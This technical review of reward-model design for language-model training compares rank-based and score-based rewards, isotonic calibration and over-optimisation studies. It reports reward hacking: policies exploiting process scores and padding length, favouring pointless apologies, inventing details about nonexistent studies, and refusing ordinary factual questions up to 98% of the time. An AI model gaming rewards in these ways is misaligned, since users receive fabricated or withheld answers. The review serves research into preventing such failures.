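Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, study rewards from a language model that rates each response with a whole number from 1 to 10. To measure how noisy these ratings are, they had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rate the same eight responses 16 times for each of 1,000 prompts. The median agreement between the 16 rankings was 0.61 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. In the worst cases, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Because the order of responses is also noisy, a method that uses only the ranking is still affected by that noise.

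Their method turns a rating into a series of pass-or-fail tests of whether it is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It standardises the results of each test within the group and adds them up, usually giving more weight to tests that about half the responses pass. This is meant to stop one wrong rating from distorting the advantages at every level.

Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization uses the spacing between ratings as well as their order, despite its name. A response rated 10 passes four more tests than one rated 6. Suppose a group of eight responses has four ratings of 5, three of 6 and one of 10. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.63, 0 and 2.53. After rescaling to the same average square, the threshold method with its simpler weighting gives −0.66, 0.04 and 2.50, so an outlier like this one keeps nearly all its influence.

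The gains are correspondingly small. Patel and colleagues trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and evaluated them on factual accuracy, conversation and instruction-following. Compared with GRPO, their preferred weighting raised the larger model's average score from 46.9% to 48.1%. Compared with MaxRL, a variant that divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation, it raised the average from 44.5% to 46.0%. The largest relative gain was 14.8%, on factual accuracy, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%.

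Reducing the noise directly also helped. Taking the most common of 16 ratings for each response raised MaxRL's win rate over the starting model in conversation from 53.2% to 54.6%. The threshold method reached 57.2% with a single rating and 59.8% with 32. GRPO's average reward crashed partway through training, unlike the threshold method's, but this was a training failure rather than over-optimisation.

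### Ranking by correctness first

The most useful experiments on ranks are in *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026). It uses problems with checkable answers, and combines a correctness check with a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps. G3PO ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, then orders the responses within each set by their process scores. It converts the ranks into advantages with GOPO's formula, giving tied responses their average rank.

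They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | GRPO | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% | 36.0% (GOPO) |
| Process score only | 36.4% | 37.1% (GOPO) |
| Both | 36.0–39.5%, depending on the weights | 42.1% (G3PO) |

With a single reward, using ranks made little difference. Results were slightly better with the learned process score and slightly worse with the correctness check. This fits the view that ranks suit learned rewards, but each figure comes from one training run.

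G3PO beat GRPO's best result on all seven benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. Pronesti and colleagues attribute this to the strict priority G3PO gives correctness, but that can't be the whole explanation. GRPO's best result came from a reward that weighted correctness at 0.8 and the process score at 0.2. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, every correct response gets at least 0.8 and every incorrect one at most 0.2, so this reward orders responses exactly as G3PO does. The two methods then differ only in how they space the responses. Unless G3PO's lead was luck, it is the clearest evidence that replacing magnitudes with ranks can improve a policy.

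They also tripled the length of training to see whether the policy would exploit the process score. The GRPO run used the unweighted sum of the two rewards.

| Method | Training | Accuracy | Process score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 tokens |
| GRPO | Tripled | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 tokens |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 tokens |
| G3PO | Tripled | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 tokens |

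Both methods over-optimised, since the process score rose while accuracy fell. Under G3PO, accuracy fell by 0.5 points instead of 1.6, but the process score also rose by only half as much, so the smaller loss may reflect slower exploitation more than greater resistance to it. The unweighted sum also never scores an incorrect response above a correct one, so the spacing of the rewards probably explains the difference here as well.

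The longer runs did not include GOPO, which has no correctness check to limit the damage, but there are signs that it would have done worse. At the end of standard training, its KL divergence was 0.024, compared with 0.018 for GRPO and 0.016 for G3PO. In a test of open-ended medical questions, judged by Claude Opus 5, GOPO's policy met 19.1% of the weighted criteria, against 45.4% for GRPO and 48.1% for G3PO. But GOPO had trained on the process score and GRPO on correctness, so most of that gap may come from the reward rather than the use of ranks.

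Using ranks made individual updates steadier. G3PO's gradient was slightly larger than GRPO's in a typical step, but it never exceeded twice its own median. GRPO's gradient exceeded twice its median in 7% of steps and once reached almost five times its median.

### Small gaps and slow learning

Converting scores to ranks magnifies small differences. In a group of eight, GOPO always places neighbouring responses 0.57 apart, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 5. GRPO also magnifies small differences when all the scores in a group are close, but it keeps small gaps small when the scores vary more. Choi and colleagues regard the amplification as an advantage because it strengthens small but reliable differences, though it is unclear how many small differences are reliable. Random errors in the order should partly cancel out over many updates, but a consistent bias would not, and a slight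 preference for longer responses could have as much effect as a large one.

On the other hand, ranks solve a problem that even an accurate reward model can have, which is that the policy learns slowly if all its likely responses get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy, the share of pairs a reward model orders correctly, does not determine how well a policy learns from it. For any starting policy, one can construct a perfectly accurate reward model that raises true quality arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that raises it much faster. With $n$ possible responses, the inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as $2/n$, which is the accuracy of a model that correctly places one good response above all the others and gets every other pair wrong. With 100 responses, that is 99 of 4,950 pairs correct. The policy can still learn quickly from such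 a model if the good response gets a much higher reward than the rest.

The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, but Razin and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, a proxy reward with more variance worked better than the true reward. They also show that a reward model can work well for one policy but not another, because its effectiveness depends on how well it separates the responses that the policy tends to produce.

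This is an argument against judging reward models by accuracy alone, but not against using ranks, because ranks guarantee some variance. In the earlier example, a prompt had two equally likely responses that scored 4 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid reduced the variance of the reward to 0.00006, whereas the quantiles, 0.25 and 0.75, have a variance of 0.0625. The drawback is that the policy gets the same incentive to learn from a prompt where the responses hardly differ as from one where they differ greatly.

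### What comparisons cannot trade off

The strongest objection is that some decisions depend on how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, A is far better.

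The paper proves that no algorithm using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always choose the best available model. Suppose there are two models and two prompts, and each model gives the better response to a different prompt. The comparisons are the same whichever prompt matters more, so the algorithm must choose the same model in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong. This would not be a problem if one available model gave the best response to every prompt, but real training involves trade-offs between prompts. In one run that trained a model directly on comparisons, the average loss improved, but the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it started.

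The quantile transform gives every prompt the same spread of rewards, so a medical question with a dangerous answer counts for as much as a request for a limerick. GOPO similarly gives every group the same set of advantages. GRPO already divides by each group's standard deviation, so switching to GOPO loses little information about how spread differs between groups. However, the switch does lose the relative spacing of rewards within a group, so a dangerously wrong response may sit only the usual gap below a dull one.

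Supporters of ranks can fairly reply that Bradley–Terry scores never contained the missing information. The gaps between those scores reflect how widely people agree, as the earlier spelling example showed, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* accepts this. If the gaps do not measure importance, discarding them cannot make the trade-offs much worse. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to collect better data or do without magnitudes.

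The paper proposes asking people how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace one response with the other. The dataset has over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, none of whom actually paid. A high value, 6.34, was for preferring a full answer about data structures to one that consisted only of the error message "#NAME?". A low value, 0.13, was for preferring a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". Dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation makes answers from different labellers more comparable.

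A model trained on these values predicted held-out values with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. Some of that improvement may only reflect a difference in units, since a Bradley–Terry loss doesn't tie its scores to money. More relevantly, fine-tuning on the values also improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which compares models' answers to difficult prompts. So the labels seem to contain useful information that comparisons lack, although people's stated willingness to pay may be a poor guide to the importance of errors they don't notice.

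Trade-offs between objectives raise the same issue. G3PO avoids it by always putting correctness first, which makes sense for a mathematics problem. Few people would want harmlessness to outrank helpfulness so strictly, since a refusal would then beat any useful answer that carried the slightest risk. A developer could add the two quantiles instead, but a ten-percentile gain in harmlessness would then count the same for a question about poisons as for one about gardening.

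How much this matters depends on what developers want from training. If they want the highest win rate, the quantile is the right reward, because its average is the win rate. But win rate is an ordinal measure, so it counts a trivial improvement and a vital one equally. Balashankar and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both rely mainly on win rates, so they could have missed a policy that improved many answers slightly but made a few much worse.

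## The view that scale should be learned from ratings after ranking

Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but they would probably rate the two about the same. Ratings can therefore show that a difference is small even when the gap between Bradley–Terry scores is large. But comparisons tend to give a more consistent order than ratings do, so supporters of this view would first learn the order with a ranking loss and then learn the magnitudes from ratings.

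### From rankings to probabilities

The method began as a way to predict yes-or-no outcomes. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) trained a model to score positive cases above negative ones, then used isotonic regression to turn its scores into probabilities.

Their justification is a short proof. The best possible ranker orders cases by their true probability of being positive, so its score must be an increasing function of that probability. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates, so that 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3 turn out to be positive. If the best ranker gives a score of 0.3 to cases whose true probability is 0.2, only 20% of them will be positive, and the ranker is not calibrated. The best ranker can therefore be calibrated only if it gives every case its true probability.

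The standard alternative, logistic regression, assumes that probability follows a logistic curve. In simulations where the true probability jumped from a floor to a ceiling, logistic regression did badly. Adding isotonic regression removed most of the error, and switching to a ranking loss gave a small further improvement.

The same was true of a document-classification task. Isotonic regression reduced logistic regression's squared error from 0.0579 to 0.0423, and adding the ranking loss reduced it to 0.0419. On hospital records, isotonic regression made logistic regression slightly worse, and the full method did no better than logistic regression alone. In a test of which people a charity should write to, the full method's choices earned $13,671, compared with $13,338 for logistic regression's. So where the method clearly reduced prediction error, calibration accounted for nearly all of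 the improvement. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, since developers already train them with a ranking loss and would only have to add the calibration.

### How CAIRO learns the order

Vanhems and colleagues extend the method from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones, such as ratings. The name CAIRO stands for "Calibrate After Initial Rank Ordering". Its first stage takes pairs of items with different ratings and minimises

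$$w\,\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the item with the higher rating minus the score of the other, and $w$ is a weight. If every pair has a weight of 1, this is the RankNet loss.

The second stage is meant to predict an item's mean rating, so the first stage has to put items in order of their mean ratings. Whether it does so depends on the weight. For two items A and B with ratings $Y_A$ and $Y_B$, Vanhems and colleagues show that the ideal ranking puts A first when

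$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(Y_A - Y_B)\big] > 0$$

They analyse three choices of weight.

| Weight on each pair | What decides the order | When this matches the order of the means |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Which item gets the higher rating more often | When the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time |
| Difference between the two ratings | The mean ratings | Whenever the means are finite |
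| Difference between the ratings' percentiles | The mean percentile of each item's ratings | Guaranteed if the noise has the same distribution for every item |

To see how equal weights can fail, suppose A always gets a rating of 5, while B gets 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B wins 60% of comparisons, so RankNet puts it first, with a score about 0.4 higher, even though B's mean rating is only 3.6. If each comparison is weighted by the difference in ratings, B's wins contribute 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and A's contribute 0.4 × 5 = 2, so A comes first. A's lead of 1.4 equals the difference between the mean ratings.

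With percentile weights, the result depends on all the other ratings in the data. If 10% of them lie between 5 and 6 and 50% lie between 0 and 5, B's wins contribute 0.06 and A's contribute 0.2, so A comes first. If these percentages are swapped, B comes first.

Isotonic regression cannot fully repair a wrong order. If RankNet has put B above A, B's calibrated value must be at least as high as A's. With equal numbers of ratings for each, both get 4.3, the average of 5 and 3.6. The worse item would then no longer get a higher reward than the better one, but it would still get the same reward.

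A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons has no ratings to use as weights, so, like RankNet, it weights all comparisons equally. It would rank an answer that delights 60% of people and seriously misleads the rest above one that everybody finds good. Strength-of-preference labels are a partial substitute for ratings. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss uses these labels as weights, much as CAIRO uses the difference in ratings.

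### How isotonic regression sets the scale

The second stage sorts the items by score and finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to their ratings. Suppose five items, from the lowest score to the highest, have ratings of 2, 4, 3, 5 and 9. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm goes through them from left to right. The 3 is lower than the 4 before it, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 3.5. The other ratings are already in order, so the result is 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5, 9.

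Sometimes one correction leads to another. If the fourth rating had been 2 instead of 5, it would have been lower than the 3.5 before it, so the algorithm would have averaged 4, 3 and 2, giving 2, 3, 3, 3, 9.

Every fitted value is the average of the ratings in its block, so the predictions are calibrated on the training data even if the scores rank items badly. Vanhems and colleagues prove that if the scores order the mean ratings correctly, this step recovers those means exactly with unlimited data. For new items, their software interpolates between the fitted values and clips any score outside the training range to the nearest end. In the example, an item that scored higher than all five would get a prediction of 9.

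That 9 comes from a single rating. Menon and colleagues warn of the same problem with probabilities. If the highest-scoring training case happens to be positive, isotonic regression predicts a probability of 1 for every new case that scores higher.

### How well CAIRO works

Vanhems and colleagues compared CAIRO with an identical small neural network trained on squared error. They simulated 6,000 items with ten features each and repeated every test five times. The table gives the results for the version with equal weights. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better.

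| Noise | RMSE, CAIRO | RMSE, squared error | Rank correlation, CAIRO | Rank correlation, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.594 | 0.667 |
| Gamma | 2.24 | 2.13 | 0.701 | 0.736 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1.42 | 1.88 | 0.858 | 0.848 |

With heavy-tailed noise, CAIRO's error was 24% lower than with squared error, although the 95% intervals overlap (1.33 to 1.51 for CAIRO and 1.37 to 2.40 for squared error). With normal noise, CAIRO did worse than squared error, which is the ideal loss in theory for that case.

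In the heavy-tailed test, the two networks ranked items almost equally well, so nearly all of the improvement was in the scale. Isotonic regression might also have corrected the squared-error network's scale, but Vanhems and colleagues did not test this. Menon and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for probabilities and found that isotonic regression accounted for most of their gain on documents.

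Weighting pairs by the difference in their ratings has the strongest guarantee, but it did slightly worse than equal weights under heavy-tailed noise, with an RMSE of 1.45. Under this weighting, an extreme rating gives all of its pairs a large weight.

They also ran the method on five public datasets. For each dataset, the table compares the RMSE of the best CAIRO version with that of the squared-error network and that of the better of two methods based on decision trees.

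| Prediction | Items | CAIRO | Squared error | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars | 392 | 3.19 | 12.32 | 2.99 |
| Crime rates | 1,994 | 0.142 | 0.190 | 0.138 |
| Computer performance | 209 | 73.7 | 334.0 | 87.8 |
| Concrete slump | 103 | 3.52 | 23.39 | 4.45 |
| Age of abalone | 4,177 | 2.12 | 3.26 | 2.17 |

CAIRO's huge leads over the squared-error network are misleading. That network had barely learned anything on the car and concrete data, where its predictions had rank correlations of only 0.05 and 0.03 with the true values. The tree methods are a fairer comparison, and CAIRO beat them on three of the five datasets. Even that result slightly overstates CAIRO's performance, because the best version of CAIRO varied between datasets.

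These results suggest that the method is competitive for ordinary prediction and may help when noise is extreme. They do not cover cases where an optimiser searches for inputs with high predictions.

### Ratings for a reward model

To apply the method to a reward model, developers would need ratings as well as comparisons. Isotonic regression averages the ratings in each block, so random errors mostly cancel out. But differences between raters would not cancel out if lenient people rated one kind of response and strict people rated another.

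A rating scale also limits how large a difference raters can record. On a five-point scale, the gap between a dangerous answer and an excellent one is at most four times the gap between neighbouring ratings. Using such a scale is better than ignoring magnitude, but its range is too narrow for the example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, where a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as an improvement in style.

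Researchers already calibrate similar scores for other purposes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses isotonic regression as one baseline for converting a process reward model's scores into probabilities of success. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates an AI judge's scores against a small set of better labels to evaluate language models more accurately. It recommends combining the judge's score with other information, such as the length of the response, before applying isotonic regression. Judges often favour long responses regardless of quality, and including length improved the ranking, which isotonic regression on the judge's score alone could not have done.

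### A separate map for each prompt

A greater difficulty is that a pairwise loss leaves the constant $C(x)$ undetermined, so the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0 and 1 and are rated 2 and 4. Two responses to another prompt have the same ratings but score 5 and 6, because $C(x)$ is 5 higher. If a developer fits one map to both prompts, the ratings in order of score are 2, 4, 2 and 4. Isotonic regression averages the middle two, giving 2, 3, 3 and 4. The gap between each prompt's two responses is now 1 point, although their ratings differ by 2.

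Online shops have the same problem. They train models to rank the products within a search, then want to know how likely each product is to attract a click or a sale. In *MLPlatt*, Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026) tested calibration methods on 200 million searches from the Polish marketplace Allegro and about 5 million from AliExpress. They measured the average gap between predicted and actual click rates, separately for each type of device on Allegro and each country on AliExpress. With a single isotonic map, the gap was 2.6 percentage points on Allegro and 7.1 on AliExpress.

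The paper's own method passes the ranking score through a small neural network that also receives details of the search, such as the device and the search phrase, but nothing else about the product. A training penalty keeps the output increasing with the ranking score, so the order within each search stays the same. The average gap fell to 0.2 points on Allegro and 0.3 on AliExpress. On Allegro, the model also became better at separating clicked from unclicked products across different searches, although ranking quality within each search did not change.

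Not all of this improvement came from the extra information. On AliExpress, a single logistic curve had a gap of only 0.6 points, so isotonic regression seems to have fitted that dataset unusually badly. But on Allegro, the logistic curve was no better than isotonic regression.

Hallman (2026), in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, reports a similar problem with advertisements on eBay, where the same pairwise score can correspond to very different chances of a sale in different searches. The pairwise model ranked products within a search better than an ordinary prediction model did, but it was more than 10% worse at separating sales from non-sales across searches. Hallman therefore discarded the pairwise scores and combined the product's rank within the search with the ordinary model's prediction.

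A developer could copy either approach for language models. Fitting a separate map for each prompt would take 330,000 ratings, assuming ten ratings for each of 33,000 prompts. A network like that of Bajger and colleagues could share information between similar prompts. A single map might also be enough if the developer first subtracted the score and rating of a reference response from those of every other response to the same prompt, then fitted the map to the differences.

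### What calibration would do to an overrated response

The rest of this subsection is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose a developer uses five-point ratings of the reference policy's responses to fit a map from raw score to reward for each prompt. Every fitted value is an average of ratings, so it lies between 1 and 5. Clipping keeps the rewards for unrated responses in the same range, so a response with a raw score of 6,000 gets the same reward as the highest-scoring response in the calibration data.

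The reward therefore has a range of at most 4. As with the sigmoid, this bound alone does little to restrain the policy when $\beta$ is small.

The ties that isotonic regression creates are more useful. In the earlier example, suppose people rate the vague answer 3, the good answer 5 and the pointless apology 1. The apology has the highest score but the lowest rating, so isotonic regression averages its rating with the good answer's, weighted by how often the reference policy gives each response. The reference policy gives the good answer 49 times as often, so both get a reward of 4.92. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives the good answer 98% of the time and the apology 2%. The apology's share at the same $\beta$ was 81% with the sigmoid and 75% with the quantile transform.

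If the ratings had included no apologies, the result would be almost the same. The apology's score would be above the training range, so clipping would give it a reward of 5, equal to the good answer's.

GRPO would also benefit. In the earlier group of eight responses, the raw scores gave the good answers a slightly negative advantage. The calibrated rewards give the four vague answers an advantage of −1 and the other four responses an advantage of 1.

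A more general result follows from the tilting formula. Take all the responses to a prompt that have the same calibrated reward $v$. Their average rating under the reference policy is $v$. The optimal policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, $e^{v/\beta}/Z$, so their proportions relative to one another do not change, and their average rating is still $v$. Averaging over all values of $v$ gives

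$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{rating}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{calibrated reward}]$$

Lowering $\beta$ never reduces the average reward, so it never reduces the average rating either. With perfect calibration for each prompt and an exact optimum, over-optimisation cannot happen, even if the reward model ranks some responses wrongly. If its ranking carried no information about the ratings, isotonic regression would give every response about the same reward, and the policy would not change.

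This is the best theoretical argument for setting the scale from ratings, and it does not apply to a fixed curve such as the sigmoid. But real training would break its assumptions in several ways:

- A map shared between prompts is calibrated only on average, and the policy can exploit prompts where the map is too generous.
- As $\beta$ falls, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and that value may come from only a few ratings.
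- PPO and GRPO do not keep tied responses in their original proportions. If apologies are easier to learn than good answers, they can become more common without any loss of reward.
- A policy that has moved far from the reference can produce responses that the reference policy almost never gave. The calibration data say nothing about those.

Developers could reduce these problems by rating new responses during training and refitting the map. They would also need to handle ties carefully. Menon and colleagues suggest breaking ties by the original score, which is harmless in prediction, but in best-of-N it would rank the apology first again.

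The ties limit training even when everything works. The policy gets no extra reward for improving a response beyond the top of the calibrated range, and if all the responses in a group are tied, they give GRPO no training signal.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a reward calibrated to ratings with isotonic regression. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) varied a different kind of reward calibration while training a model to write efficient code. The results differed by about as much as those of repeated runs of the same setup, which varied by 1 to 2.5 points. A likely reason is that GRPO partly cancels shifts that affect all rewards in a batch.

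Other studies test parts of the idea. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tests how a model trained with a ranking loss holds up when an optimiser searches for designs it ranks highly. The task is to find the best design, such as a DNA sequence or the body of a simulated robot, using only a fixed set of designs with known scores. The usual method trains a network to predict the scores, then adjusts a design step by step to raise the prediction. This often fails because the search finds designs that the network overrates, which is the same problem that occurs in RLHF.

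Tan and colleagues argue that accurate predictions are unnecessary, since any model that orders all designs correctly gives its highest score to the best one. They trained several existing methods repeatedly and checked whether errors on unfamiliar, high-scoring designs predicted the quality of the final design. A measure of ranking quality was the better predictor but still a weak one, with an average rank correlation of 0.26 across five tasks, compared with −0.10 for squared error.

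Their own method set the scale afterwards simply by standardising the network's outputs, so that the search could use the usual step size. With its two best losses, it ranked 2.2 and 2.7 on average among 22 methods, and the next best averaged 5.9.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the ranking loss. On a task of designing a four-legged robot, the complete method scored 0.949 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.273. Replacing squared error with the best ranking loss in gradient ascent raised its score only to 0.280. The two most successful losses, ListNet and RankCosine, use the sizes of the target scores as well as their order, and both did better than RankNet, which uses only the order. The results therefore support training on relative scores, but they are weak evidence for ignoring magnitude in the first stage.

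Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) test calibration without an optimiser in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, which extends *AtC*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They combine people's comparisons into one ranking, giving more weight to reliable judges, then use isotonic regression to adjust a model's predictions to fit that ranking. The order comes from people and the scale from the model, which is nearly the reverse of calibrating a reward model with human ratings.

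If the human ranking is correct, the adjustment can only bring the predictions closer to the truth. In the pooling example, suppose the five predictions are 2, 4, 3, 5 and 9 and the true values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The adjustment reduces the total squared error from 2 to 0.5.

In one test, 300 people judged the number of dots in 30 images, and a simple program counted the dots in damaged copies. The adjustment reduced the program's mean squared error from 11.75 to about 9.6. An order based on people's rankings worked better than one based on their numerical estimates for all four kinds of image damage. This supports taking order from comparisons.

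The results were less consistent when people compared the reading difficulty of 490 documents. The adjustment cut the model's error from 29.0 to about 8, but the human judgements alone had errors of 7.8 to 9.0, depending on the method used to combine them. With standard Bradley–Terry scoring, the human scores were slightly more accurate without the model's predictions.

Xie and colleagues also reversed some pairs in the ranking to see how much error the method could tolerate. Accuracy declined gradually up to about 400 reversals and collapsed after about 500, when the adjusted scores became almost constant. If a reward model failed this way, the failure would at least be fairly safe, because a nearly constant reward would give the policy little to exploit.

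The closest study that includes both isotonic regression and training against the resulting reward is *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini to rate videos of robots from 1 to 5 and to compare pairs of them. The ratings contradicted the comparisons in 20% of pairs. The study used isotonic regression to adjust the ratings as little as needed to agree with the comparisons, rounded them to whole numbers, and trained a reward model on the ratings and comparisons. It corrected the labels before training the reward model, whereas CAIRO calibrates the scores afterwards.

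The 4-billion-parameter reward model's overall score on human-labelled tests rose from 77.1% to 78.0%. Its ratings agreed with its own comparisons 71.9% of the time, up from 64.8%. Accuracy improved only with a further stage of reinforcement learning on the edited ratings. Without that stage, the overall score was 76.6%.

They then used the reward model to train a system that generates videos of a robot following an instruction. Annotators preferred its videos to those from a system trained with an older reward model, RoboReward, in about 69% of 68 comparisons. But RoboReward was trained only on individual ratings of the robot's progress, while the new model was also trained on comparisons and on questions about what the videos showed, so the advantage may have had little to do with isotonic regression. The experiment did not track quality as optimisation continued, so it cannot show whether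 the reward was harder to exploit.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct comparisons. If the comparisons share a bias, the method can replace accurate ratings with wrong ones. CAIRO would keep the accurate ratings, but it could use them only to turn a wrong order into a tie.

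## The view that the errors lie in the ranking itself

If a reward model scores a pointless apology above a correct answer, rescaling the reward can at best make the two tie. On this view, rescaling only postpones over-optimisation, and developers should focus on ranking responses correctly.

Best-of-N sampling can test this view because it ignores the size of the scores. If quality falls as N grows, errors in their size cannot be the reason.

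### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose response quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores each response at its true quality, except that a random one in a thousand gets an extra 100 points. The table shows the mean quality of the response that best-of-N picks.

| N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
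| With errors | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one overrated response | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Whenever the sample contains an overrated response, best-of-N picks one. If there is only one, its quality averages 0, the same as a random response. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and best-of-N picks the best of them, so the mean quality recovers slightly. If the overrated responses were gibberish with an average quality of −3, the pick from 10,000 samples would average about −1.5.

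A strictly increasing transformation would not change any of these numbers. They would also be almost the same if the error were 10 points instead of 100. Yet this reward model orders about 99.9% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real reward models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, so the proxies' errors did not come from noisy labels. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

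$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $b$ how quickly that benefit declines; each method has its own values. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times that at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

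Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, so larger proxies did better almost entirely because $b$ was smaller. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

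Gao and colleagues also tried several KL penalties with PPO. A penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, rescaling the reward should also do no more than stopping early, because it is equivalent to changing the penalty weight.

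The fall in the gold score under best-of-N must come from ranking errors. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so one would expect it to do worse if errors in size did much additional harm. But its gold score peaked higher than best-of-N's. This isn't conclusive, because the two methods search for high scores in different ways, but it suggests that errors in size were not the main problem in these experiments.

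Not every error of order makes quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and error have equal variances, quality rises by half a point on average for every extra point of score, so a higher score always means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore needed another explanation for the fall in quality. They suggest that reward models make worse errors on responses unlike their training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Heavy-tailed errors could also make quality fall.

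### Later measurements

Other researchers have found similar patterns with open models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with correct labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern with PPO and a different family of models.

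In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a KL penalty of 0.005. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute the levelling off to the penalty.

Their experiments also show what the reward models got wrong. Two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, predicted held-out preferences equally well. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details at least 97% of the time. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so much less often, but they left ordinary factual questions unanswered 67% or 98% of the time, depending on the policy, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

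These policies had learned to produce responses that their reward models scored highly. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy already scored invented details higher on average than admissions of uncertainty. Rescaling the scores would not have changed most of these rankings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a theoretical reason to think that the information in the comparisons limits the gain, whatever scale developers choose. In their model, response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

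$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, so on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant, and the bound reflects how good the best of that many random draws is likely to be. It holds for every method of turning comparisons into scores. Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that uses only the order of the compared responses and comes within a constant factor of the bound.

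They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each thousandfold increase in data should add less than the one before. This formula fitted about equally well for best-of-N and for exponential tilting, which also uses the size of the scores. This suggests that the two methods depend on data in the same way, though they may not have reached the same quality.

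### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ensemble of reward models can change the order of responses, because a response that one model overrates may get a low score from another. Suppose two reward models each overrate one response in a thousand, as in the earlier example, and the developer uses the lower of the two scores. If their errors are independent, both overrate only one response in a million, and the mean quality at N = 10,000 rises from 1.5 to 3.8. Averaging the two scores would not work, since a response that one model overrates by 100 points would still gain 50.

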